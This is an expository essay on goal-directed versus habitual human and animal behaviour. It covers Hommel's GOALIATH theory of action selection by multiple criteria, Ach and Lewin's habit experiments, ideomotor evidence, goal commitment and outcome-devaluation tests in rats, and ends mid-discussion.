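# Goal-Directed Behaviour That Satisfies Only Some of an Agent's Criteria

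## The question and the terms it needs

Behaviour is goal-directed, in the ordinary sense, when an agent acts to bring about a result. Psychologists have long contrasted it with habit, in which a familiar situation seems to trigger a familiar response whether or not the person currently wants the result. Much of what people do fits neither description well, because one action can serve some of a person's goals while defeating others.

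A common illustration is a lapse while driving. In *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, a column for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic (2020) describes someone who drives to work every morning. One morning this person sets out for the shops on the other side of town, drives for a while, and then realises that they have driven straight to the office. The driver stopped at the lights, took the bends smoothly and followed a road that needs little thought, so the journey was safe, smooth and familiar, as most drivers prefer. It failed only to reach the shops, which was the reason for the trip.

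Someone who means to drive to the shops may drive to the office instead. Many psychologists would say this drive is not goal-directed, because the cues of an ordinary morning triggered the old route despite the driver's goal. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, treat such lapses as a conflict between a goal that the situation activates and one that the person has consciously formed. The situation's goal can direct behaviour unless the person exerts enough control to inhibit it. Neuroskeptic finds this ingenious but is not fully persuaded, since the driving still has no purpose in relation to the driver's conscious goal.

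In *Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control* (2017), the psychologists Hommel and Wiers count all behaviours as goal-directed "if they only satisfy some criteria held by the agent", and add that this arguably applies to all human behaviour investigated so far. Here "only" means that satisfying some criteria is enough, not that others must go unmet. A driver who reaches the shops by an easy road has acted in a goal-directed way, and so has a driver who ends up at the office, provided the road there had something this driver favours. The phrase "held by the agent" narrows the claim a little, because a scenic road to the office does not satisfy a criterion by being scenic if the driver cares nothing for scenery.

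### Two things called criteria

Hommel and Wiers use the word "criteria" for two different things, at one point within a single paragraph. In the sentence quoted above, criteria are what the agent uses to choose an action. They can be as concrete as an instruction to press the left key with the left index finger, or as loose as "be fast" or "do something good". Some come from outside the agent, such as an instruction or the scene in front of it, and others from inside, such as a plan, an impulse or a preference. A selection criterion is a feature that the agent's own action selection favours. The driver has several at once. Some come from the traffic code, others from a liking for comfort, and the one about the shops from an empty fridge. Such mixed criteria differ in origin, act on the same choice and may conflict.

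Elsewhere in the article, criteria are conditions that researchers apply from outside to classify behaviour. Hommel and Wiers discuss independence from intention, sensitivity to reward, and rationality. Under sensitivity to reward, they take up two conditions that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990. The "belief criterion" is whether the behaviour depends on knowledge that the action causes the outcome, and the "desire criterion" is whether it depends on the outcome's current value to the agent. Conditions of this sort are tests of goal-directedness, so "belief test" and "desire test" are less confusing names for these two.

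An action that meets only some of the agent's selection criteria falls short of what the agent wanted, whereas one that passes only some of the tests leaves researchers with incomplete evidence that a goal produced it. Hommel and Wiers point out that drug use by an addicted person commonly passes both the belief test and the desire test, since the person rightly expects a high and probably enjoys it. The same act may still fail one of that person's selection criteria, the wish for a long and healthy life.

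The drive to the office is nearly the opposite case. It meets several of the driver's selection criteria. But a researcher who took arrival at the office as the outcome would find that the driver knew where the road led and had no use for the office that morning, so the drive seems to pass the belief test and fail the desire test. If the researcher took an undemanding journey as the outcome instead, the result of the desire test might be different. A test result therefore applies to the outcome the researcher picked, and an agent who acts for several reasons gives the researcher several to pick from.

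### Goal, habit, deliberate and automatic

Austin and Vancouver (1996) gave a common definition of goals as internal representations of desired states, which may be outcomes, events or processes. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021), a later and fuller statement of Hommel's theory, uses a less demanding definition that doesn't mention desire. It defines a goal as whatever allows an agent to represent aspects of an action's outcome beforehand, to be sensitive to the difference between the expected and the actual outcome, and to behave differently in the same situation. The driver clearly has goals in this sense at the level of steering: they expect the car to follow the bend, correct it when it drifts, and could have taken another turning. It is much harder to say which destination, if any, they represented during the drive.

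Hommel also warns against inferring goals from behaviour too quickly. In Heider and Simmel's 1944 study, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described it as a story and attributed intentions to the shapes. Observers find goals a convenient way to summarise complicated movement, and Hommel treats it as an empirical question whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that summary.

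The disagreement over "habit" is about more than wording. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe habits as associations in memory between a context and a response. People form them by repeating a rewarded behaviour in a particular context, which then brings the response to mind directly. In their example, familiar surroundings set a professor walking along his usual path across campus, which now ends at a barrier. He begins consciously pursuing his goal only at the barrier, where he chooses another way into the building.

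Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, accepts "habit" only as an everyday description of an action that someone tends to prefer. On his view, the professor would take the old path because it is quick and easy, and those are among his criteria for choosing. On the view of Wood and colleagues, he takes it because the surroundings trigger it, and its quickness is incidental. Both sides can accept that a habit is a learned tendency to respond to a context and that repetition builds it, but they disagree about whether it depends on a current goal. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on the paper by Wood and colleagues, similarly identifies the core of the debate as the extent to which stimulus–response associations and representations of goals each mediate habitual behaviour.

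An action is deliberate if the agent chooses it by considering what it would bring about. Researchers use "automatic" for a group of features that need not occur together, so it is not simply the opposite of "deliberate". Hommel cites Moors and De Houwer's list of eight features, including unintentional, unconscious, efficient, fast and goal independent. Some researchers call a process automatic only if it has every feature on their list, while others accept various combinations. The looser usage suits the commute better, because the driver turns towards the office without intending to, without noticing and with little effort, yet can presumably stop as soon as they notice. It is therefore more useful to call an action automatic if it has at least one of four features, which are being unintended, outside awareness, effortless or hard to stop. Goal independence is better left off the list,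 since including it would settle by definition whether automatic behaviour can have a goal.

Hommel also describes how explanations that appeal to automaticity can be circular. Experimenters often define control as compliance with their instructions, and automaticity as the absence of control. If they then attribute a participant's failure to comply to an automatic process, they are only restating that the participant failed to comply.

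### Ach's experiments and Lewin's objection

The German psychologist Narziss Ach brought the conflict between will and habit into the laboratory. In *On Volition*, a lecture to naturalists and physicians, Ach (1910) starts from the observation that if someone says "mother" to an educated adult, "father" comes to mind in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. If the adult has first resolved to find a rhyme, the same word brings up something like "brother". Ach inferred that an intention leaves an after-effect, the determining tendency, which steers thought even against its strongest associations.

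Ach measured the strength of this tendency by pitting it against habits he had trained in his participants. They first read series of nonsense syllables aloud repeatedly, often over several days. In some series every second syllable reversed the one before it, as in "dus sud" or "rol lor". Ach then showed a learned syllable and set a task that conflicted with the habit. Someone who had read "dus sud" many times now had to find a rhyme for "dus" without saying "sud". Participants might take about 800 milliseconds when they only had to say the first syllable that came to mind, but up to 2,500 when they had to work against the habit. After enough practice, they blurted out the learned syllable even though they had firmly resolved to follow the instruction. Ach called the number of repetitions at which this started to happen the "associative equivalent" of the will. For one participant making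 a moderate effort, it was between 100 and 120. Beyond that, the participant could follow the instruction only with the greatest concentration.

This gives a simple reading of the commute, in which the driver has followed the road to the office hundreds of times but has only once formed the intention to go shopping, and held it weakly.

Kurt Lewin set out to extend Ach's method but ended up rejecting the theory behind it. Eder and Dignath (2021), in *Associations do not energize behavior*, reconstruct the experiments from his two 1922 articles. With up to 300 learning trials for each syllable, Lewin repeatedly found no interference, although his participants could recite the lists quickly and without error. He had mixed in unfamiliar syllables, so participants got used to constructing a new answer each time. When he took the unfamiliar syllables out, interference appeared after only eight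 practice trials. Lewin concluded that repetition does not supply the force behind a habit. In his view, a participant has to be ready to reproduce what they have learned, and this readiness comes from their intentions and needs.

By modern standards the evidence is thin. Lewin tested participants one at a time and used no inferential statistics, and most of the experiments he reported produced null results. But his main finding held up even when tested by Simoneit, one of Ach's own students, who found interference with Ach's procedure but not with Lewin's. In 1935 Ach conceded that closeness in space and time alone could not create a habit's pull, though he still trusted his method.

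Lewin's best-known illustration is a door that opens when its handle is moved up instead of down. Hommel and Wiers cite it as a case in which intending the new movement is enough to overcome thousands of earlier downward pushes. Eder and Dignath point out that it was a thought experiment, but they mention a related 1938 study in which Wickens trained people to avoid a shock by pressing a finger down. When he repositioned the arm so that lifting the finger avoided the shock, most of them reversed the movement at once.

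Lewin's door example also applies to the commute. He expected no trouble when an experimenter asks someone to open the door, but he did expect the old downward push when the person is on their way to the next room, because opening the door is then a routine step inside a larger activity. Turning at the junction is similarly a step inside the activity of driving somewhere, so Lewin's theory allows for the slip about as readily as Ach's does. Ach attributes the slip to repetition, while Lewin attributes it to the driver's present aim of getting somewhere, which has called up a routine that belongs to another destination. Observing that people make such slips therefore cannot show which theory is right. Eder and Dignath, who side with Lewin, even grant that his alternative is not falsifiable, because nobody can rule out a latent need or unspoken intention.

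Both positions have modern versions. Dual-route accounts attribute intentional and automatic behaviour to two different processes, and Hommel and Wiers find such accounts in research on addiction, moral reasoning, decision-making and social behaviour. They themselves hold a single-mechanism account, in which one selection process produces both kinds of behaviour. In their account, the agent matches selection criteria against event files, which are stored bindings between movements and the effects those movements have had.

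### Three possible answers

One can answer the question about the drive to the office permissively, strictly, or by refusing a plain yes or no.

Hommel and Wiers take the permissive view that an action is goal-directed if it satisfies at least one of the agent's selection criteria. On this view, the drive to the office is as goal-directed as a successful trip to the shops, but it meets different criteria. Theorists then don't need to distinguish two kinds of action, and Hommel and Wiers see no reason why meeting a short-term goal should need different mechanisms from meeting a long-term one. However, the definition may be so broad that it excludes nothing.

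The strict answer is that behaviour must meet every criterion to count as goal-directed. Under Heyes and Dickinson's conditions, the drive is goal-directed only if it depended both on the driver's knowledge of where the road leads and on the value of getting there. It fails if the driver would have gone to the office that morning whether or not they had any business there. Experiments can check whether behaviour meets these conditions, but the researcher has to say which outcome the action was for, and Hommel doubts that people often act for just one.

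The remaining answer has two versions, which are easy to confuse. In the graded version, the drive has a single position on a continuum from more to less intentional behaviour. Hommel and Wiers consider this option and reject it because researchers have no agreed way to decide where a given behaviour belongs. In the relative version, the question can be answered only for a named criterion, so the drive gets a separate yes or no for each one. It was goal-directed with respect to "familiar" and perhaps "easy", but not with respect to "reach the shops". Neuroskeptic's reply to Kruglanski and Szumowska leans towards this version. Someone who holds the relative view can agree with Hommel and Wiers that familiarity guided the drive, and with a strict tester that the driver was not trying to get to the office.

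## How an action is selected by several criteria at once

A driver may want to reach the shops, stay safe and avoid effort, but can turn the wheel only one way at each junction. Hommel's 2021 theory, GOALIATH ("GOALs guide Intentional Actions THrough criteria"), is an attempt to explain how several wishes produce a single movement. It builds on the Theory of Event Coding, a general account of how people perceive events and plan actions that Hommel and three colleagues published in 2001. The older theory described how memory represents actions, but explained little about how the task or situation determines which action a person performs. Hommel and Wiers used selection criteria to explain this.

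### How movements and effects become linked

The learning part of the theory goes back to the nineteenth century, when ideomotor theorists such as Lotze, Harless and William James tried to explain how the idea of a result can set the body moving. When an infant's hand closes around a cup for the first time, the infant cannot have intended this, because it did not yet know what the movement would lead to. But the motor pattern, the brain activity that drives the muscles, is still active when the infant feels the grip and sees the cup in its hand. Because the motor pattern and the codes for these sensations are active together, they become linked in an event file, which joins the motor pattern to features such as "grasp" and "cup". Activity in one part of the file then tends to spread to the rest, so activating "grasp" and "cup" can bring about the movement.

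On this view, infants acquire goals as they learn what their movements do. The traditional view is that infants have goals from birth and lack only the bodily control to reach them.

Ideomotor theorists often describe the last step as "thinking of" the effect, though Hommel does not mean conscious thought. In his theory, the activation of the effect codes causes the action, and any conscious experience of wanting the cup may result from that activation.

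An event file can also record how difficult the movement was, how fast it went, how it felt and in what situation it took place. Practice could therefore influence a choice without forcing it, because practice makes a movement easier, the file records the ease, and a person who cares about saving effort will tend to choose that movement. This effect depends on a criterion the person currently holds. Hommel also allows that repeating an action in one context makes its file more specific to that context and so more likely to be selected there. This second effect is close to what Wood and colleagues call a habit, and it depends less clearly on anything the person currently wants.

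### Three ways to grasp a cup

Hommel and Wiers illustrate selection with a right-handed person who has previously grasped cups with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. This person now wants to grasp a cup and has five criteria: "grasp", "cup", "successful", "fast" and "easy". Each active criterion excites every event file that contains the matching feature, so the files for all three ways of grasping become active to some degree. The files then inhibit one another until one prevails and its motor pattern drives the movement. The file that matches the most criteria is the most likely to win.

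The theory comes without numbers for this process. Hommel did not set out to implement GOALIATH as a working program, although computational models exist for the ideomotor learning on which it rests, among them *IDEONAMIC*. The arithmetic below is therefore an illustration and not Hommel's. It gives each file one point for every criterion it matches and makes the probability of choosing file *i* proportional to the exponential of its score:

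$$P(i) = \frac{e^{g s_i}}{\sum_j e^{g s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the file, and the gain $g$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the choice.

| | Right hand | Left hand | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | yes | yes | yes |
| Cup | yes | yes | yes |
| Successful | yes | yes | no |
| Fast | yes | no | no |
| Easy | yes | no | no |
| Score | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability at gain 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
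| Probability at gain 0.5 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

If the person only wants to grasp something, "grasp" is the only active criterion. All three files match it, so each has a one-third probability of being selected. Hommel uses this to explain why abstract goals lead to more varied behaviour than concrete ones. An abstract goal activates many files about equally, so the goal alone doesn't determine which one is selected. Hommel and Wiers suggest that the person then either adds further criteria or falls back on a spontaneous, random preference.

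Now suppose the person is about to shake hands with someone and wants to keep the right hand free. This adds a sixth criterion, which the left hand and the foot satisfy and the right hand does not. The scores become 5, 4 and 3, and at gain 1 the person still uses the right hand about 67 per cent of the time, the left hand 24 per cent and the foot 9 per cent. So the person usually chooses an action that fails one of their own criteria because it does well on the other five.

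Criteria can have different weights. If keeping the right hand free counts three times as much as each of the others, the scores are 5, 6 and 5, and the left hand is selected about 58 per cent of the time. The left hand fails on speed and ease instead. None of the three files meets all six criteria, so every choice leaves at least one criterion unsatisfied, whatever the weights are.

The drive to the office works the same way. The turn towards the office matches "familiar", "easy" and "smooth", while the turn towards the shops matches the one criterion that prompted the trip. The driver ends up at the office if that criterion is too weak at the junction to outweigh the others. The theory does not predict how weak the criterion must be for this to happen, and inferring the weights from the turn the driver took would make the explanation circular.

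### Metacontrol

The gain in the formula represents what Hommel and Wiers call metacontrol, which determines where a person's style of selecting actions falls between persistence and flexibility. In a persistent state, the criteria influence the event files more strongly, and the files compete more strongly with one another, than in a flexible state. A single gain can show only the combined result of these two effects. When the gain falls from 1 to 0.5, the person still uses the right hand most often, but uses the left hand or the foot in more than a third of cases. At a gain of 2, the person uses the right hand about 98 per cent of the time. When "grasp" is the only criterion, the three files remain tied at any gain because there is no difference between them to amplify.

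Flexibility is useful because an agent that pursued its current goal no matter what would miss events that matter for its other goals. Hommel and Wiers therefore think that adaptive behaviour requires a balance between persistence and flexibility, though they admit that not enough is known about what shifts it. Rewards for good performance and conflict between possible responses seem to increase persistence, whereas a good mood unrelated to performance seems to increase both flexibility and distractibility. Hommel adds another influence, a form of meditation in which people observe their thoughts without reacting to them. Studies have found that it broadens attention and helps people produce varied ideas, as one would expect if criteria had less influence on selection.

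These outside influences, such as a reward or a mood, are important for the theory because they let researchers change the flexible state independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Otherwise, researchers would be inferring the state from varied behaviour and then using it to explain that variety, which is the circular reasoning Hommel criticises in research on automaticity.

Hommel and Wiers suggest that when people are short of mental resources or motivation, as when they are tired, criteria such as efficiency become more influential, and these favour familiar actions. They regard this switch to familiar actions as an adaptive feature of human cognition, whereas a dual-route account would take it as evidence that deliberate control had broken down and a stimulus-driven process had taken over. In the formula, making some criteria more influential alters the actions' scores and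 can change which action ranks highest, while a change in gain leaves the ranking as it was.

### Checking the result, and what makes it a goal

Ideomotor theory does not explain how a person knows whether a movement worked. Hommel takes that explanation from comparator models, a family of theories that came out of cybernetics. In these models, a goal produces both a motor command and a prediction of what the person should see and feel. The person then compares the prediction with the feedback from the movement, and the difference is the error. However, comparator models say little about how a goal leads to one movement rather than another. GOALIATH joins the two approaches by using the effect codes in an event file twice, first to help select the file and then as the standard for judging the result. Someone who reaches for a cup and closes their hand on air registers a mismatch with the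 codes "grasp" and "cup".

People respond to such mismatches. When participants in an experiment press the wrong key, they often press the right one immediately afterwards without being asked, and they tend to be slower on the next trial even if they don't correct the error.

How people generate the prediction is less clear. Comparator models usually attribute it to a forward model, which takes a copy of the motor command and computes the sensations that should follow. Dogge, Custers and Aarts accept in *Moving Forward* that people predict the effects of their actions on the environment, but see little reason to think that motor-based forward models produce these predictions. Such models originally explained effects closely tied to the body, such as the feel of a moving arm. The objection weakens GOALIATH less than comparator models in general, because an event file already contains the remembered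 effects, so the theory need not derive them from a motor command.

Hommel's definition of a goal includes three abilities: anticipating an outcome, checking it, and behaving differently in the same situation. He requires the third because a system that only reacted to stimuli could still anticipate the result of each reaction and check it afterwards. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles made of a few simple parts, which respond to a light in ways that observers would readily call purposeful. But the simplest of them would always respond to the same light in the same way, whereas people's behaviour varies. They eat more when they are hungry, and even very sociable people sometimes want to be alone. In GOALIATH, this variation comes from changes in the active criteria, so the same cup in front of the same person can excite different files at different times.

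### Where criteria come from

Instructions are the easiest source of criteria to study. If an experimenter asks someone to press the left key whenever a green light appears, the person links "green" to "left", and "left" then acts as a criterion. An adult probably has thousands of event files that contain "left", and searching them all would take far too long. Hommel assumes that the instruction also prepares the files for the permitted key presses, so that only these few are serious candidates.

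Biological drives also supply criteria. Past experience links the feeling of hunger to features such as "edible", "tasty" and "bring to the mouth", and the stronger the feeling, the more these features influence selection. The psychologist Stanley Schachter suggested in 1971 that people who are less sensitive to internal signals rely more on external ones, such as the time of day or the sight of food. For them, the clock activates the criterion "eat" whether or not the body needs food.

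Acquired needs are harder to explain. Psychologists describe some people as having a strong need for achievement, power or affiliation, and Hommel expects such people to favour actions with matching features. But he points out that "need for achievement" is only a label for a pattern in someone's behaviour, so it cannot explain why the matching criteria stay active. He proposes that people store these criteria in their representation of themselves, which he calls a Me-file. Because people perceive themselves whenever they are awake, the criteria in this file would receive constant support. His evidence is indirect. People come to perceive an artificial hand as their own if it moves in time with their movements, which shows that new features can enter the representation of one's body, but not that a wish for achievement enters the same way.

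Some criteria may come from recent experience alone. In one study, participants who had repeated rapid speech aloud were later faster at an unrelated task. In another, reading the names of fast animals had a similar effect. Hommel interprets these results as cases in which the criterion "fast" became active without any larger goal, though he notes that researchers dispute whether some findings in this field replicate.

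Hommel concludes that any feature can act as a criterion if it is active enough, so the brain does not have to place a goal in a separate store before it can influence action. Other theorists, such as Miller and Cohen, propose a dedicated system with a small capacity in the prefrontal cortex. Hommel thinks they do so because they studied mainly arbitrary laboratory tasks. A rule such as "press the left key when the light is green" has no drive or lasting interest to support it, so the participant has to make an extra effort to keep it active. On this account, the better a criterion fits what someone cares about, the less effort it needs and the more automatic the resulting action will look. Theories that equate intentional action with effortful control would then leave out much of what people most want to do.

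### A patchwork of criteria

Many psychologists arrange goals in a hierarchy. Going on holiday, for example, consists of packing the bags, loading the car and driving to the destination, and packing the bags consists of smaller steps. Hommel thinks the criteria that guide an action are much less orderly. Someone packing a bag may also want to do it quickly, involve a family member and use the space well. None of these wishes is a step in packing or a part of going on holiday, and each may come from a different source. These criteria all influence the choice of action at the same time, and they may contradict one another.

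On this view it can be impossible to say how many goals an action has. Hommel imagines someone who is hungry and would also like to join her friends at the cinema. Inviting the friends to dinner matches both "hunger-reducing" and "socially interactive", so she chooses that. One could describe this as two goals that happened to coincide or as a single new goal, and Hommel sees no fact that would settle which is right. For the same reason he doubts theories that say people optimise one quantity, such as effort, information or rationality. Optimising each of these is unlikely to lead to the same action every time, so each is probably only one of the influences on which action is selected.

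The patchwork is a change from the earlier article, in which Hommel and Wiers still wrote of the "hierarchical nature of goals", some of which last seconds and others years. The case for dropping the hierarchy is incomplete. The packing example shows that some criteria apply across the levels of a hierarchy, but the levels could still exist. Matching features also doesn't explain why people pack their bags before they load the car. Actions with several steps seem to need some structure that keeps the steps in order, even if many unrelated wishes influence how people carry out each one.

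### Evidence that people anticipate effects

Elsner and Hommel (2001), in *Effect anticipation and action control*, tested the ideomotor part of the theory in four experiments, each with two phases. In the learning phase, participants pressed one of two keys, and each key produced its own tone, high or low. In the test phase, the tones came before the key presses. When a tone signalled a response, participants found it harder to press a key if that tone had previously followed the other key. Hearing the tone had apparently activated the movement that used to produce it. This is evidence that the link between movement and effect works in both directions, as the theory requires.

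In that experiment the participants heard the tone before they acted, so the result shows only that perceiving an effect can prompt an action. In Kunde's experiments, the effect came only after the response. In work from 2001 that Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) summarise, participants pressed a key softly or forcefully, and the press produced a quiet or a loud tone. They responded faster when the loudness matched the force. Since they heard no tone until they had pressed, their expectation of the tone must have influenced the response.

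Kunde (2003) found a similar effect for duration, using short and long key presses that produced short or long tones. Longer tones also made participants start later and hold the key for less time. In a second experiment, he told participants beforehand which response to make, and the advantage of a matching tone persisted. He inferred that at least part of this advantage arises after people have selected a response.

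Brain imaging provides similar evidence. In a 2010 study by Kühn and colleagues, which Hommel describes, participants made movements that brought up pictures of faces or houses. Before the movement, brain areas that process faces or houses became active, depending on which picture was about to appear.

It is much less certain that the anticipated effect selects the movement. Hommel acknowledges that the brain activity could be a by-product with no causal role. Kunde's results are harder to dismiss in this way because the expected tone changed how fast people responded. But the tone could affect speed without affecting which action someone chooses, and the experiment with advance instructions indicates that part of its influence comes after the choice. Harrison and Ziessler (2016) judged that many experiments had clearly shown effect codes to be active during planning, but that their function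 in preparing an action was still under discussion. In *Too Good to be True?*, Herbort and Butz (2012) considered the claim that anticipations trigger actions directly hard to test, and noted that most studies use settings far simpler than everyday life.

These experiments also vary one effect at a time. GOALIATH's distinctive claim is that several criteria from different sources add up in a single competition, and pairing two keys with two tones does not test that. The evidence better supports what the theory shares with older ideomotor theory than what it adds.

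### Associations or causal beliefs

In *Thoughts About Actions and Outcomes* (2023), the psychologist Ruud Custers argues that the main experiments on ideomotor action have another possible interpretation, in which participants built a causal model (beliefs about which action leads to which outcome) and used it during the test. Earlier experiments by Sun, Custers and colleagues, published in *Ideomotor Action* (2020), reported evidence that people learn the links between responses and outcomes automatically, but not that they carry out the responses automatically. Custers concludes that ideomotor action may be more flexible, and depend more on the situation, than researchers had assumed.

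He argues that the link between a movement and its outcome cannot be fixed, because the same press of a finger produces a letter on a computer, a note on a piano and a ring at a front door. Repetition could plausibly link the movement to the feel of pressing, which is always much the same, but less easily to outcomes that change from one place to another.

Hommel and Eder (2024), in *Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think*, reply that this criticism targets an outdated version of the theory. People can form an event file after a single experience, by imitating someone else or by following a verbal instruction, so the theory does not depend on slow repetition. It also does not matter that one movement has many outcomes, because selection starts from the outcome the person wants and not from the movement. Event files also include the context. In the coffee cup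 example, Hommel and Eder note that if a person's dominant hand is occupied, the same criteria will favour the free hand, or even a foot.

They also argue that beliefs could not produce the effects found in the experiments. Someone who believes that the left key produces a high tone has no reason to press that key on hearing one. The belief is about what the action causes, whereas in the experiments the tone activates the action. The effect also occurs when the tone or picture is too brief for participants to notice consciously, when they are busy with a demanding second task, and in infants and animals with little ability to reason. Stimuli can even prime an action that leads to a painful electric shock, which nobody would choose as a strategy.

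These are good reasons to doubt that conscious reasoning explains all of the findings. Hommel and Eder's reply also cites weaker evidence from completely paralysed patients, who could not produce voluntary actions but could answer questions through a brain–computer interface, such as whether Berlin is the capital of Germany or France. Knowing a fact about Berlin is different from believing something about what one's own movements cause, so these patients may have lacked the beliefs that Custers has in mind.

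Custers's published conclusion is also more modest than the reply suggests. He claims that causal models could produce ideomotor action too, not that associations never do. According to Hommel and Eder, event files may form in one trial or over many, and may be easy or hard to change, without affecting how selection works. This flexibility protects the modern theory from Custers's objection, but it also means that few findings about learning could count against it.

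The dispute also bears on the belief test. Hommel and Wiers think their account incorporates this test, because people select actions by anticipating the consequences. But when a tone activates a key press through an old association, it is not obvious that the person knows the key caused the tone. If people select actions mainly through such associations, an action could follow from an anticipated effect and still fail the test.

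### Does the competition ever stop?

The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer compared committing to a goal with Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. In their model, people first weigh up what to pursue and then carry it out, with little further thought about alternatives. Hommel finds this misleading because, in his view, event files go on competing after a person has decided, and which one is strongest can change during the action.

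His evidence comes from quick, simple movements. Even when a fully reliable cue indicates which key to press next, participants respond faster if the stimulus appears on the same side as that key. When a hand is already moving towards one target, the presence of others still affects it. And people correct wrong key presses so quickly that selection seems to have continued after the mistake.

Yet people are reluctant to give up a goal once they have chosen it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the cost of each either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal when they learned the costs, although they had not yet invested anything in it. So the reluctance cannot come only from a wish to recover time or money already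 spent.

The review gives several reasons why this stubbornness could be useful. Someone who has decided to make lasagne can stop thinking about other recipes, which saves mental effort. They are also less likely to give in and buy a takeaway on the way home. A concrete goal can also motivate people when the value behind it is too abstract to guide each step. For example, someone may play football for their health but spend the match trying to score.

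Hommel accepts that people tend to stick to their goals and that commitment predicts success, especially in difficult tasks. He admits that psychologists lack a mechanistic explanation of commitment, and suggests his Me-file as one possibility. GOALIATH could also treat a past decision as a criterion, so actions that fit the chosen goal would receive an extra point.

But an extra point would not explain another result that Holton and colleagues report. Participants worked towards a chosen goal step by step while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored news about the alternatives but still reacted when their own goal lost value. In the illustrative formula, these two kinds of news have the same effect on the odds between two options. If the right hand scores 5 and the left hand 3, the odds at gain 1 are about 7.4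 to 1. They fall to about 2.7 to 1 whether the right hand loses a point or the left hand gains one, and the two effects remain equal if the right hand gets a constant bonus. Something else must therefore reduce the influence of information about the alternatives. Participants with stronger commitment were worse at reporting what they had seen of the other goals, which suggests that they paid less attention to them.

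Hommel's theory may be compatible with such a filter, since it already includes a way for people to give more weight to features they expect to be relevant. Part of the apparent conflict also comes from timescale, because his evidence covers fractions of a second within a task, while the research on persistence covers goals that people pursue over many steps. Someone's hand can drift towards the wrong cup without that person reconsidering whether to have coffee. Continued competition between movements is therefore only limited evidence that goals keep competing too.

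Holton and colleagues don't accept a strict Rubicon model either, because it doesn't make clear how people abandon goals. They suggest that people compare the current goal with a stored standard, such as the rate of progress they expected. Animals seem to decide when to leave a feeding place in a similar way, by comparing its yield with the average for the surroundings. If that is right, a person can give up a failing goal before any particular alternative becomes attractive, whereas in a pure competition another goal must first become stronger than the current one. GOALIATH includes a comparison between expected and actual effects, which could supply the signal to stop. However, Hommel uses it to evaluate individual actions, not to decide whether a longer pursuit is still worthwhile.

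## Testing whether an action depends on its outcome

GOALIATH explains how an expected outcome could produce an action, but nobody can tell from the action alone whether it did. A hungry rat presses a lever in much the same way whether it is trying to get food or responding to a lever that past rewards have linked to pressing. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when something about the outcome changes, so psychologists train an animal to perform an action, change the outcome, and see whether the action changes too.

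### Why researchers require both tests

Heyes and Dickinson proposed the belief and desire tests in 1990 to decide when researchers may say that an animal acts on a belief and a desire. For example, researchers might explain a rat's lever pressing by saying that the rat wants food and believes that pressing the lever causes food to arrive. The tests check whether the pressing depends on both that belief and that desire.

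Neither test is enough by itself, because a belief and a desire explain an action only together. A rat that knows pressing the lever delivers food may not press it when full, and a hungry rat that doesn't know this has no particular reason to press it. If the second rat still presses more when it is hungrier, hunger may simply be making it more active, or drawing it towards anything it has encountered near food.

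Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended these conditions against Allen and Bekoff, who thought they took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history. People are quick to see intentions, even in a sunflower that turns to the light or a mimosa that folds its leaves at a touch. Heyes and Dickinson therefore wanted researchers to state when they would give up an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. A well-adapted response is not enough to show that an animal has beliefs and desires, since evolution can produce sensible behaviour in an animal that does no reasoning. A fixed response and a reasoned action may look the same in natural surroundings, so the experimenter has to arrange an unnatural situation in which they would differ.

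Dickinson and Balleine later stated three conditions for goal-directed choice, which Shea, Krug and Tobler adopt in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (2008). Two correspond to the belief and desire tests. The third is that the animal must represent the outcome while it is acting. In practice this needs no separate experiment, because an animal that adjusts at once to a change in the outcome's value must have had some representation of that outcome.

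### Outcome devaluation

Researchers usually apply the desire test through outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sucrose pellets, and then makes that food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever. One way is to let the rat eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such pairings, the rat eats far less of the food. A milder way is to let the rat eat its fill of the food shortly before the test. The experimenter then gives the rat access to the lever again and counts its presses while the lever delivers nothing.

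The steps are ordered so that the rat never becomes ill after pressing and has no chance to learn that pressing is a mistake. If it now presses less, it has apparently combined what it learned separately about which food the lever brings and what that food is now worth. The experimenter also withholds the food during the test, because pellets would give pressing an unpleasant result, and even a rat that had merely linked the lever with pressing would gradually stop.

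In Shea and colleagues' account, a habit system stores a value for each action, built up from past rewards, and chooses by comparing these values, which theorists call cached values. Poisoning the sucrose away from the lever does not change the cached value of pressing, and only further experience of pressing can correct it. A drop in pressing at the very start of the test is therefore evidence that the rat used information about the food itself.

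Rats press less anyway once food stops arriving, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported two experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and the others ill after eating the free food. When tested without food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so sickness alone cannot explain the difference, and the rats must have remembered which food the lever used to bring. Older theories, such as those of Thorndike and Hull, had no place for such a memory because they held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response without becoming part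 of what the animal learns.

In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla made the comparison within each animal. They trained rats extensively on two actions that each earned a different food. After they paired one of the foods with a toxin, the rats worked less for that food in particular (Eder and Dignath, 2019, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*).

An experiment by Corbit, Muir and Balleine (2001) shows why it helps to offer a choice between two actions. Rats pressed one lever for pellets and another for a sucrose solution, and then ate or drank one of the two until they were sated. Rats with an intact nucleus accumbens core, a region deep in the forebrain, pressed less on the lever that had earned that food. Rats with damage to the core pressed less on both levers. With only one lever, a researcher might have concluded that the rats with damage had also adjusted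 to the value of a specific food.

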